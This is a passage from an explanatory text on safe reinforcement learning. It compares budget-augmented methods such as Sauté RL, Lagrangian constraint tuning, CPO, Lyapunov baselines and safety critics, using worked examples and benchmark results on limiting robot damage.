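This comparison is a little unfair because going left exactly five times also averages 5 units of damage, so it satisfies the average limit and earns just as much. But the two plans are equally good under an average limit, and the usual methods would not find the steady one because they search only among policies that choose actions from the current state alone.

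### Sauté RL

A table of minimal budgets is no use to a robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings. *Sauté RL*, whose name comes from "safety augmented", applies the same idea to neural networks. Sootla and colleagues give each step a cost l of any size from zero up, and the run a total allowance d. They track the remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes after each step to

z ← (z − l) / γ

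where γ is the discount factor for costs. The division keeps the budget in the units of the current step. With γ = 0.9, a learner that has 10 left and spends 1 has 9 left, and 9 now buys as much as 10 on the next step, when each unit of cost counts for less. In the experiments they set γ to 1, so the update was plain subtraction, and they divided by d so that z always started at 1.

The network receives z along with the state. While z is at least 0, the learner incurs the ordinary cost of the task (Sootla and colleagues minimise costs rather than maximise rewards). Once z is below 0, it instead incurs a fixed penalty n on every remaining step. A wrapper around the simulator handles all of this, so the learning algorithm needs almost no change. Sootla and colleagues used the wrapper with three model-free algorithms and two that learn a model.

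Unlike the table of minimal budgets, the wrapper does not forbid any actions in advance. The network learns which actions cause too much damage by exceeding the budget and being penalized, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training.

Their first test was swinging a pendulum upright while limiting the time it spent near a forbidden angle. They trained five networks with each algorithm and tested each on 100 runs. With the wrapper, all three model-free algorithms stayed within the budget on every run, but the standard methods for average limits did not. Sootla and colleagues describe these wrapped policies as safe with probability one, but 500 runs can't establish that. If the runs were independent, a policy that exceeds the budget on one run in 200 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of staying within it on all 500.

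An average limit can allow too much damage in some runs, even when the motion has no randomness. In a double pendulum experiment, policies trained under an average limit were careful from some starting positions and ignored the limit from others, and the careful runs offset the damaging ones in the average.

The next table gives safety costs recorded during training in two other tasks. In one, a robot arm had to avoid a region, with a budget of 10. In the other, a simulated car drove to a goal beside an unsafe area, with a budget of about 20. All four learners used versions of TRPO, an algorithm that changes the network's policy in small steps.

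| Learner | Arm: mean cost | Arm: 99th percentile | Car: mean cost | Car: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.15 | 19.36 | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Average limit, adjustable multiplier | 6.44 | 14.85 | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Average limit, constrained policy optimization | 9.95 | 13.18 | 16.75 | 73.00 |
| Sauté | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Sauté scored only slightly lower on the car task than the two learners that limited average damage, with 2.81 against their 2.91. The comparison on the arm task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the multiplier method had not converged there.

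The car figures also show that the guarantee did not hold in every run. At least 99 per cent of Sauté's runs did no damage, so the mean of 0.22 comes from at most 1 per cent of them, which must have averaged about 22 or more. At least one run therefore went over the budget of 20, and Sootla and colleagues report a few such outliers. Nearly every run left the whole budget unused, which is safe but is not what a designer who set that budget had asked for.

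On the double pendulum, the learner without the counter z in its network's input became overcautious, left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. Removing z made little difference on the single pendulum, because every run started in nearly the same position and the budget ran down in much the same way each time.

Training with a different random budget on each run produced one network that worked for a range of budgets. The designer could then choose the budget after training.

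### Does the guarantee survive approximation?

Sauté's guarantee holds only when the penalty for exceeding the damage budget is infinite, because any chance of exceeding it then makes a policy's expected penalty infinite. In practice, Sootla and colleagues use a finite penalty n, which only approximates this and can allow some policies to exceed the budget however large n is.

The size of the penalty limits how likely the best policy is to overspend. Suppose task costs lie between 0 and 1, some policy never overspends, and a penalty of n per step continues for ever once the budget is gone. The safe policy's total discounted cost is at most 1/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor for the task. A policy that overspends within T steps with probability q has an expected discounted cost of at least q × γᵀ × n/(1 − γ). The best policy's expected cost cannot exceed the safe policy's, so its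 q is at most 1/(nγᵀ). With γ = 0.99, n = 200 and T = 200, that is 3.7 per cent.

Raising n tightens this bound but also makes training harder. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but some such runs reappeared when n was 10,000 or more. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary costs in this task were between 0 and 1.

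The calculation also assumes the best policy for the given n. A trained network only approximates that policy, and no theorem covers this approximation, so the evidence for Sauté's claim of safety on every run comes from test runs. The table of minimal budgets does have a proof, which applies to small problems with complete lists of outcomes.

### How hard the calculation is

Finding the best policy can be hard even with a full description of the problem. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that the task is NP-hard when constraints must hold on every run, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The difficulty arises because the amounts of damage can be of any size. If the possible amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number of possible totals can double with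 every step, and the counter needs a value for each total.

This problem does not arise when the damage at each step is either 0 or 1. The total after H steps is then at most H, so K needs at most H + 1 values. For a problem with eight states, two actions and ten steps, working backwards from the last step takes roughly 14,000 elementary operations.

For general costs, McMahan found a way to get close to the best policy. Rounding the costs would be the obvious way to shrink the counter, but rounded costs could let a policy exceed its budget. His algorithm instead tracks how much reward the policy still has to deliver, and rounds that. The budget stays exact, and only some reward is lost. The running time is proportional to

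H⁷ |S|⁵ |A| (r/ε)³

where r is the largest reward on a single step and ε is the total reward the designer is willing to lose. This counts as efficient in theory, but with the same eight states, two actions and ten steps, r = 10 and ε = 0.1, it comes to about 7 × 10¹⁷. The result settles a question about what is possible and is not a practical recipe.

Enforcing several constraints at once is harder. McMahan points out that with two budgets of general costs, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. Two small budgets that count yes/no events, such as scuffs and spills, remain manageable because the table needs only one copy for each pair of remaining amounts.

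### Later versions

Recent work still uses the counter but often relaxes the requirement that damage stay within the limit with certainty. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) is an exception. It applies Sauté's update to language models and tracks the remaining safety budget while the model writes its answer.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) limits the average amount by which runs exceed the budget. Unused budget does not count, so a very safe run cannot make up for a bad one. The paper compares this with an ordinary limit on average damage in a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals. The budget was 25, and both learners saw how much of it remained.

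The learner with the ordinary average limit had mean damage of 24.4, just within the budget, but went over the budget on 36 per cent of its runs, close to the third in the left/right example. The learner with the limit on excess went over on 9 per cent, and its reward was 33.3, compared with 34.0 for the first learner. A third learner, trained for that one budget instead of a range, went over on only 0.7 per cent, but its reward was 30.1. There is no proof of how close the method comes to the best policy, and its constraint includes a small tolerance, so we should expect some runs to go over the budget.

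*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) comes closer to the minimal budget. Its learner may take an action only if the lowest expected future damage after it fits within the remaining budget. This replaces the worst case in k* with an average, so the learner can run out of permitted actions. In the original Ledge example, going forward has an expected damage of 0.1, so a budget of 0.1 permits it. If the walker then slips, a fall is certain, and the remaining budget of 0.1 is too small to permit any action.

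Brahmanage and Kumar let the budget rise after bad luck. Leaving out discounting, the new budget is the lowest expected cost from the next state plus the amount to spare before the step. A walker that goes forward with a budget of 0.3 has 0.2 to spare. Its budget becomes 1.2 after a slip or 0.2 after reaching Goal, and the average weighted by probability is still 0.3. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that policies following this rule keep the expected cost within the limit, but the rule cannot cap the damage in any single run because the budget rises after a slip.

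The method is designed for learning from existing records, where the learner cannot experiment. On a task built from ship movements in the Singapore Strait, it completed 88 per cent of voyages, compared with 73 per cent for the best of three rival methods. But it came too close to other ships slightly more often than that rival did (a rate of 0.26 against 0.23).

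## Limiting average damage with an adjustable price

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits average damage but guarantees nothing about any single run. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. In this model, the learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward R(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) is at most ξ.

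If the problem is small and the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds the best policy. A model-free learner can't use this method, so it usually uses the multiplier λ from the single penalised reward, but software now sets λ.

### A limit instead of a price

The method starts from an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ( C(π) − ξ )

If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger λ pushes the expression down without end. If a policy respects the limit, the lowest value the expression can take is R(π), at λ = 0. So the policy whose lowest value is highest is the best policy within the limit. For any fixed λ, the term λξ is a constant, and what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, where c is the cost of the step. Training therefore alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting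 the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α( C(π) − ξ ) )

where α is a step size. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used the same rule for their patrol robot, but their robot kept adjusting its weights at work and could see them. In ordinary Lagrangian training, λ changes only during training, and the designer keeps the policy that exists when training stops. (That policy may have to randomize, as in the earlier example with two actions.)

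OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the benefit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving may be profitable. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the software raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The accompanying paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point as the Ledge example, that a designer cannot work out the right price before training.

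The range of good prices can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a fixed price of 1, the robot accumulated a very high cost, and with a price of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Keeping the cost separate also lets the learner store a cost value, the expected discounted cost that follows an action under the current policy. Vamplew and colleagues described how this separation lets a learner adapt immediately when priorities change, which matters more here because λ changes throughout training. Unlike the barrier table, a cost value measures how risky an action is. But it changes whenever the policy does, and it doesn't rule out any actions.

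Some critics object that constraints only move the problem, because someone must still write the cost function, and a mistake in it can make the learner unsafe. Ray and colleagues reply that people's judgments can train a cost function just as they can a reward. They also expect costs to transfer better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. The price does not transfer in the same way, because it depends on how much reward the new task offers for taking risks.

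### Why damage and price swing

Suppose the designer in the Ledge example accepts a discounted cost of 0.0405 per run, which is half the cost of always taking the short way. The walker may then take the short way on half its runs, and it falls on five runs in a hundred overall. The two routes score equally at a price of 10.

Let p be the share of runs on the short way, with the walker always going forward from Ledge. In each round, the software measures the cost, updates λ with α = 100, and then changes the policy by

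p ← p + 0.25 × ( 0.81 − 0.081λ )

keeping p between 0 and 1. Here 0.81 is the extra reward from the short way and 0.081 is its cost.

| Round | Price λ | Runs on the short way | Falls per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 87% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 6 | 16.2 | 82% | 8.2 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 12 | 10.3 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 14 | 2.9 | 23% | 2.3 |
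| 16 | 0 | 62% | 6.2 |

The swing happens because λ adds up past excesses. In round 5, λ passes 10 and the walker starts to use the short way less. But the walker is still over its limit, so λ keeps rising, and by the time damage is back to the permitted level, λ is almost twice what it should be. It then stays above 10 until the walker has nearly abandoned the short way, and the same thing happens in reverse.

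Over the whole cycle, the walker takes the short way about half the time, so its average damage is close to the permitted level. But the final policy depends on when training stops. After round 4, the walker falls at twice the permitted rate, and after round 12, it gains almost no reward from the falls it is allowed. Cutting both step sizes to a tenth makes each cycle ten times as long but doesn't shrink the swing.

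In larger problems the trade-off between reward and damage is usually curved, which tends to damp the swing, but noise can restart it. If the true rate is 5 falls in 100 runs and the software estimates it from only 20 runs, there will be no falls in the sample about 36 per cent of the time, and the software will lower the price.

Engineers have long dealt with this problem in thermostats and cruise control by using a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The ordinary update for λ uses only the sum. If the software also adds 200 times the current excess cost to the price, the share of runs on the short way in the Ledge example peaks at 82 per cent, dips to 43 per cent, and is close to half by round 16.

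### A limit of zero

Because damage is never negative, limiting expected damage to zero is equivalent to requiring zero damage with probability one. Lagrangian training can be applied to this strict problem, but the usual convergence proofs don't cover it. They assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have expected damage strictly below the limit, and no policy can have expected damage below zero.

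The proofs need the spare room to keep the price within bounds. Let π₀ be a policy with C(π₀) below ξ, and let R* be the highest reward possible within the limit. At the correct price λ*, no policy scores more than R*, so

R(π₀) + λ*( ξ − C(π₀) ) ≤ R*

and therefore

λ* ≤ ( R* − R(π₀) ) / ( ξ − C(π₀) )

For the walker with a limit of 0.0405, the best reward is 7.695, and the long way earns 7.29 with no damage. The bound on the price is therefore (7.695 − 7.29)/0.0405 = 10, which is exactly the right price. With ξ = 0, the denominator is zero for every safe policy, so there is no finite bound.

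A suitable penalty can exist even when the bound no longer holds. In a finite problem, some finite penalty is always enough to enforce zero damage. If the walker starts as before but has a damage limit of zero, λ rises to about 23 in six rounds, the walker stops taking the short way, and neither λ nor the walker's route changes after that.

With continuous actions, there may be no such price. If the limit is ξ, the robot that leans out a distance x and falls with probability x² should lean out by √ξ, which requires a price of 1/(2√ξ). This price is 5 for a limit of one fall in 100 and 500 for one in a million, and it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero.

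When the limit is zero, λ also can't fall, even if it is too high, because damage is never negative. Neural-network policies usually give every action some probability, so damage never stops completely and λ keeps rising. Eventually the reward hardly affects what the learner does. Setting a small positive limit avoids this but gives up the strict guarantee.

### How well the final policies do

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, calculates a new price at every update, so past excesses over the limit don't carry forward. It estimates how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost, then takes the step that most increases reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. The step must stay inside a trust region, which means the new policy's choices can differ from the old one's by only a small amount δ on a standard measure.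 If no step in the region meets the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

The experiments compared CPO with Lagrangian training on two tasks: running in a circle, and collecting apples while avoiding bombs. The learners were a simple point robot, a four-legged robot and, on the circle task only, a humanoid. Each result averages 5 or 10 training runs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task. Lagrangian training usually ended within the limit too, so the two methods differed mainly in how they behaved during training.

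Two years later, a larger comparison by Ray and colleagues reversed the ranking, with CPO doing poorly compared with Lagrangian methods. They used Safety Gym, which has 18 tasks combining three robots, three goals (reaching a place, pressing buttons or pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes on every run, so a learner cannot memorise a path. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers, so a bias against CPO is an unlikely explanation for its poor results.

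*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the benchmark and tested 16 algorithms on 54 tasks. The table below comes from its results for 20 navigation tasks and 6 tasks in which a robot earns reward for speed but must stay within a speed limit. PPO is a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies, and TRPO is the similar one from the Sauté experiments. Costs are multiples of the cost limit, and rewards are relative to PPO with no constraint.

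| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit | Speed tasks within the limit | Highest cost on any task | Median reward, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| PPO, adjustable multiplier | 14 of 20 | 5 of 6 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| TRPO, adjustable multiplier | 8 of 20 | 4 of 6 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| PPO, multiplier with PID control | 9 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 2.9 | 0.12 |
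| CPO | 8 of 20 | 6 of 6 | 4.0 | 0.57 |

On the speed tasks, the methods mostly kept the cost within the limit. PPO with an adjustable multiplier cut the average cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent. On the navigation tasks, three of the four constrained methods exceeded the limit more often than not. The fourth, PPO with an adjustable multiplier, did better partly because it sometimes learned to do very little. For example, with a four-legged robot that had to press buttons, it incurred 3 per cent of the allowed cost and earned 1 per cent of the reward earned without the limit.

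Implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on a task where a car presses buttons, and the final damage was 1.75, 3.30 and 3.65 times the limit. They also note that CPO's approximations can lead to bad updates. With differences this large and so few training seeds, neither the 2017 ranking nor its reversal is strong evidence of which idea is better.

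### Damage during training

A learner can cause thousands of accidents before it reaches a safe policy. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the final policy's reward, the damage it causes, and the average damage over the whole of training. The training average matters most if the learner trains in the real world.

In Lagrangian training, the price starts at zero if the designer has no better guess, so damage has to exceed the limit before the price can rise. Learning a new skill can also push damage over the limit later in training. The four-legged robot that Achiam and colleagues trained this way stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and damage rose faster than the price could. They also tried starting the price at 1,000 for the point robot, which kept it within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

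CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. If the learner solves each update exactly, the new policy satisfies

C(π) ≤ ξ + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost under the old one. The bound is weak for typical discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never be more than 100, so the bound rules out nothing once ε is above about 0.07. The good behaviour of CPO in the 2017 experiments is therefore evidence about those tasks, and the theorem explains little of it.

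In the 2023 benchmark, Ji and colleagues found that Lagrangian training with PPO spent more of its time both far above and far below the limit than CPO did. Adding PID control made training steadier and reduced the time far above the limit, but on the navigation tasks the final policies met the limit less often than those trained without it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) counts every violation as a simulated car learns two tasks, driving to a goal past four pillars and following a circle inside a square wall. It trains each method five times and compares totals after 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second. CPO and a standard learner with no constraint, whose runs ended at the first violation, had the two highest totals on both tasks. CPO had the most violations on the first task, and the standard learner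 had the most on the second.

This comparison puts CPO at a disadvantage. CPO learned much more slowly than the other methods, so the totals come from an early stage of its training. It was also allowed to do some damage, but the comparison counts every violation as a failure. CPO would still have been a poor choice for a designer who needs few accidents during training. The experiment did not include Lagrangian training.

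### Starting from a safe policy

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim to keep every policy during training within the average limit. They assume that the learner starts with a policy that already satisfies it. From this baseline they build a Lyapunov function L(s), a tool that engineers use to prove that a system stays stable. Here it works as an allowance of future cost for each state. The allowance at the start of a run is at most ξ, and a new policy is acceptable if in every state

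d(s) + E[ L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

where d(s) is the cost of being in state s. In words, the cost now plus the average allowance in the next state must fit within the present allowance. If this holds in every state, the expected total from the start cannot exceed ξ. A limit on whole runs has become a separate check in each state.

In the walker example, without discounting, the limit is now five falls in a hundred runs, or 0.05 per run. The baseline always takes the long way and turns back at Ledge, so it never falls. One version of the method divides the unused 0.05 equally among the baseline's four steps, giving 0.0125 per step. The allowance is then 0.05 at Start, 0.0375 after one step of the long way, 0.0625 at Ledge and 1.0125 on Slope.

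At Start, the walker may then choose "short" up to half the time, since 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.0375 = 0.05. At Ledge, it may go forward up to 24 per cent of the time. If it took both actions as often as allowed, it would fall on about 2 per cent of runs, well under the 5 per cent limit. The next update uses the new policy as its baseline and can allow these actions more often.

Chow and colleagues prove that each update keeps the policy within the limit and never makes it worse at the task. The proof requires exact values, which a learner with a neural network only estimates. Finding the best policy also requires assuming that the baseline is already close to it and leaves part of the limit unused, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

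The updates are still safe at a limit of zero, but how much they permit depends on the baseline. If the baseline turns back at Ledge, the allowance there is zero, and the walker may take "short" but never "forward", as in the barrier table. If the baseline never reaches Ledge but would go forward there, the allowance at Ledge is positive, and "short" is forbidden too.

The experiments used a grid of 625 squares, with obstacles on 30 per cent of them in the standard setting. Each step on an obstacle counted as 1 unit of damage, the limit was 1 or 5, and every move had a 5 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Once the Lyapunov learners had found a policy within the limit, all their later policies stayed within it. Lagrangian learners often collected less reward and were more likely to exceed the limit, even with a multiplier chosen by an extensive search.

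These learners began with a random policy, though, to make the task harder. They had to find a safe policy first, and the theorem doesn't cover the damage they did before finding it. A designer without a safe baseline has the same problem, because a model-free learner has to do some damage to find the least damaging policy, which is the obvious candidate for a baseline.

### Where an average is the right target

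For some kinds of damage, only the total matters. Suppose the left/right learner's damage is wear on a part that the owner replaces after 5,000 units. With an average limit of 5, the damage on a single run typically differs from the average by about 5.5. Over 1,000 independent runs, the total will be within 7 per cent of 5,000 about 95 per cent of the time, so the owner can plan the replacement. The same is true of energy use and small errors that are easy to correct.

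An average limit also lets the learner use its permitted damage where that earns the most reward. For example, a delivery robot might do no damage on half its routes but be unable to avoid 10 scuffs on each of the others. An average limit of 5 scuffs per run would allow every delivery, while a cap of 5 on each run would stop half of them.

Tests can also estimate average damage, to within about 0.34 units after 1,000 runs in the left/right example. However, no number of runs without damage can prove that damage is impossible.

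The argument holds only if the absence of damage on one run can make up for damage on another. That is true of wear on a robot with one owner, but not of drug doses, because a patient who gets a dangerous dose gains nothing from the next patient's safe treatment.

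## Neural networks that predict later damage

To limit average damage, a learner only needs to estimate expected damage. To avoid damage altogether, it needs to know which actions can lead to damage, and the barrier table records this separately for each state and action. This works in a small maze, but the state of a humanoid robot with 29 joints contains at least 58 numbers, a position and a speed for each joint. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ states.

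A neural network replaces the table with a function. It takes the sensor readings as input and produces a score. Similar inputs usually produce similar scores, so the network also gives an answer for states that never came up in training, though the answer may be wrong. A network that predicts whether, or how probably, an action leads to later damage is a safety critic. ("Critic" is the usual name in reinforcement learning for a network that scores the actions of a policy.)

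Training works much as it does in Q-learning. For each recorded step, the software computes a target from the damage signal and the network's own score for the next state. It then adjusts the network to bring the score for the current action closer to that target.

### Three kinds of safety critic

Let i(s) be 1 if state s counts as damage and 0 if it does not. Let h(s) be the distance from s to the nearest damage, with negative values for states inside the damaged region. Three equations are in common use:

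| What the critic predicts | Equation | Score if damage is avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted probability of damage | q(s, a) = i(s) + γ(1 − i(s)) E[ q(s′, a′) ] | Low |
| Smallest future distance to damage | v(s, a) = min{ h(s), max v(s′, a′) } | Above 0 |
| Whether damage is unavoidable | b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min b(s′, a′) | 0 |

The inner maximum and minimum are over the actions available in the next state.

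SQRL (2020) and Recovery RL (2021) use q, the discounted probability of damage. Without the discount factor, q would be the probability of damage. If a′ is the policy's next action, q measures the risk of damage under that policy, which another policy might reduce.

The distance v comes from control engineering, where reachability analysis finds the states from which a system can stay safe. The classical method needs the equations of motion and solves them on a grid, so it is impractical with more than a few variables. In 2019 Jaime Fisac and colleagues adapted it to learners that have only the steps they have experienced and a distance reading. The score is the closest the learner will come to damage if it acts as well as possible from now on.

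The binary critic b is a version of the barrier table that replaces the table with a neural network and minus infinity with 1. Castellano and colleagues proposed it in their 2024 paper on safety critics for systems in which each action has only one possible outcome.

If the car that needs 25 metres to stop has only 20 and brakes at once, b is 1, because no action can prevent the collision, and v is not above 0. The car collides on the fourteenth step, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted probability is 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23. A car with a 25 per cent chance of a collision on its next step and no risk after that would have almost the same discounted probability.

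### What discounting hides

The discount factor is there for a mathematical reason. Without it, the equation can have several solutions, and repeated updates may not settle on the right one. With γ below 1, every pass over the states shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its size, so only one solution can exist. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, prove this for a generalised version of q. The distance critic gets a unique solution in the same way if its equation becomes

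v(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max v(s′, a′) }

The cost is that distant damage almost disappears. If nothing is random, as Hao and colleagues note, the score from a yes/no signal is γ to the power of the number of steps until the first damage:

| Steps until certain damage | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
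| 200 | below 0.000001 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Discounting would do no harm if the scores were exact. Hao and colleagues prove that the score is zero if and only if the policy never does damage, so the designer could forbid every action that scores above zero. But a network's scores are never exact, and a safe action may score 0.003, so the designer has to choose a threshold above zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, the learner treats an action as safe even if it is certain to cause damage 22 or more steps later. A threshold of 0.005 would catch damage that is certain to happen 50 steps ahead, but only if the network's errors were well below 0.005. It would also forbid any action with more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of immediate damage.

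The discounted distance critic has a worse problem: even its exact score can have the wrong sign. Suppose a robot stays at a distance of 1 from damage for n steps and then, whatever it does, moves to −1 and stays there. The equation gives its first action a score of 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive whenever the damage is at least seven steps away. At 50 steps the score is 0.99, compared with 1 for a robot that always stays at a distance of 1. To reject this action, the designer would have to require a score above 0.99, which would also exclude most safe behaviour. With γ = 0.99, the score at 50 steps is −0.21, which has the right sign, but the score is positive when the damage is 69 or more steps away.

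Moving γ closer to 1 helps, but it slows learning. Each pass is guaranteed only to reduce the error to at most γ times its previous size, so cutting the error to 1 per cent of its initial size may take 44 passes with γ = 0.9, 459 with γ = 0.99 and about 46,000 with γ = 0.9999.

### A critic without a discount

Castellano and colleagues omit the discount and accept that the binary equation has several solutions. One solution forbids everything and is useless. Each of the others identifies a region where the system can stay safe forever, and which it cannot enter from outside.

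Suppose a robot can stay safely on either of two islands, A and B, and can cross a one-way bridge from A to B. The equation then has three solutions. One correctly marks both islands as safe. Another marks only A as safe, and so forbids the bridge. The third is the useless solution, which marks neither island as safe. Marking only B as safe is not a solution, because a robot on A can cross to B, which makes A safe too. A solution can therefore wrongly mark a whole island as unsafe, but not just part of an island if the robot can move freely on it.

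If the designer knows one safe spot on B, only the correct solution remains. Knowing a safe spot on A rules out the useless solution but not the one that forbids the bridge. Castellano and colleagues therefore train their network with a set of states and actions known to be safe, such as those near a balanced position or on the path of a controller that already works.

Training starts by fitting the network to these known-safe examples. The learner then practises, choosing at random among the actions that score below one half. After each batch of runs, the software uses the binary equation to compute a target for every recorded step, and adds the steps with targets of at least one half to a set of unsafe examples. It trains the network until the network classifies all the safe and unsafe examples correctly, recomputes the targets with the changed network, and repeats the process until nothing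 changes.

The check mainly corrects steps that the network wrongly allows. A step whose target is below one half joins neither set, so the procedure does not correct a network that wrongly forbids it. The network's errors should therefore tend towards caution.

Castellano and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to keep from falling past the horizontal. The state was the pendulum's angle and speed, and the motor had five settings. The known-safe examples came from a small grid around the upright position. They retrained the network after every ten runs of up to 200 steps each. For comparison, they trained Fisac's distance critic with γ = 0.9999, giving it the angle remaining before the horizontal. They used five random seeds for each method.

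The learner with the binary critic fell clearly less often during training. After training, a policy that chose at random among the actions that critic marked as safe almost never fell. With the distance critic, the same kind of random policy avoided every fall only at the strictest thresholds, which also left it fewer actions to choose from.

This is weak evidence against discounting. With γ = 0.9999, a fall 200 steps ahead still has 98 per cent of its weight, so discounting can have done little to hide it. Slow or inexact learning is a more likely cause of the distance critic's errors. The two learners also explored differently, which affects how often they fell during training, and only the binary learner had examples known to be safe. The pendulum has only two state variables, and Castellano and colleagues call the results preliminary.

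### What a distance adds to a yes/no signal

A yes/no signal is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still 0 when it is one degree above the horizontal. A learner that has never fallen has recorded only zeros, and a critic that marks everything as safe fits that record perfectly. A distance reading shows that the second position is worse, so the learner can learn about danger from a near miss.

But someone has to define the distance. For the pendulum it is an angle, and for a speed limit it is the limit minus the speed. For a humanoid near a person, *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers the robot's 31 body parts with points and measures how far any of them gets into a protected area. There is no obvious distance to an allergic reaction, and a supervisor who labels a scene as damaged or undamaged does not supply one. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement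 Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of specifying such distances outside controlled settings as one of the limits of its method.

A distance can also be a poor measure of damage. Zhang and colleagues point out that theirs ignores how hard the robot hits someone and how badly it injures them. A gentle touch that reaches 10 centimetres into the protected area counts as worse than a hard blow that reaches 5 centimetres.

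Hao and colleagues use a signal between the two. It is 0 as long as every constraint holds and rises towards 1 as the violation gets larger, so the learner can distinguish a scuff from a crash. In an emergency-braking task, their policy stayed safe from every state they tested and came within about 1 per cent of the best possible result on average. But the exact signal contains no more warning than a yes/no signal does, because it is also 0 until something goes wrong. (The smoothed version they use for training is very slightly above 0 near the limit.)

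In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) keep the yes/no signal but train the critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will still be running normally after the next H steps. The software labels each recorded state by checking what happened later in the same run, so every state in the last H steps before a failure immediately becomes an unsafe example. In the binary procedure, information about a failure reaches earlier states only through the network's own predictions.

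Failures become rare as the robot improves, and a network trained mostly on recent successes can lose the ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from each set.

The robot was trained in a simulator and tested with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven ground. It completed more runs than it did with a standard PPO policy or one with a learned one-step safety rule, and the gap was largest when disturbances were frequent. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and intervened too often, so the robot earned less reward and sometimes failed more.

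A fixed horizon is a sharper form of discounting, since damage after step H does not count at all. Half a second seems to suit a robot that stumbles and falls quickly, but it would be too short for the speeding car, which needs 2.5 seconds to stop. The labels also record only what the policy did, so a state that led to damage counts as unsafe even if a better policy would have recovered from it.

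### When damage is already unavoidable

Once every action leads to damage, the binary critic gives them all a score of 1, so the learner can't use it to choose between them. The discounted probability is lower when damage comes later, so a learner that picks the lowest score postpones the damage. With the distance critic, the learner picks the action with the smallest worst violation, but *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can leave it in unsafe states forever.

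Suppose a robot is standing at the shallow end of a flooded room, where it takes 2 units of damage per step for as long as it stays. Walking out takes two steps through deeper water, at 3 units each, and after that the robot is dry. The worst violation is 2 if it stays and 3 if it leaves, so a learner that minimises the worst violation stays in the water.

Ganai and colleagues minimise the discounted sum of damage instead. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 for leaving and 20 for staying, so the robot walks out. They prove that in a system without randomness, if some policy can get back to safety, the best policy under their rule also does so, with the least total damage. The proof requires γ to be close enough to 1, which in the flooded room means above 0.58. With γ = 0.5, the sum is 4.5 for leaving and 4 for staying, so the robot stays.

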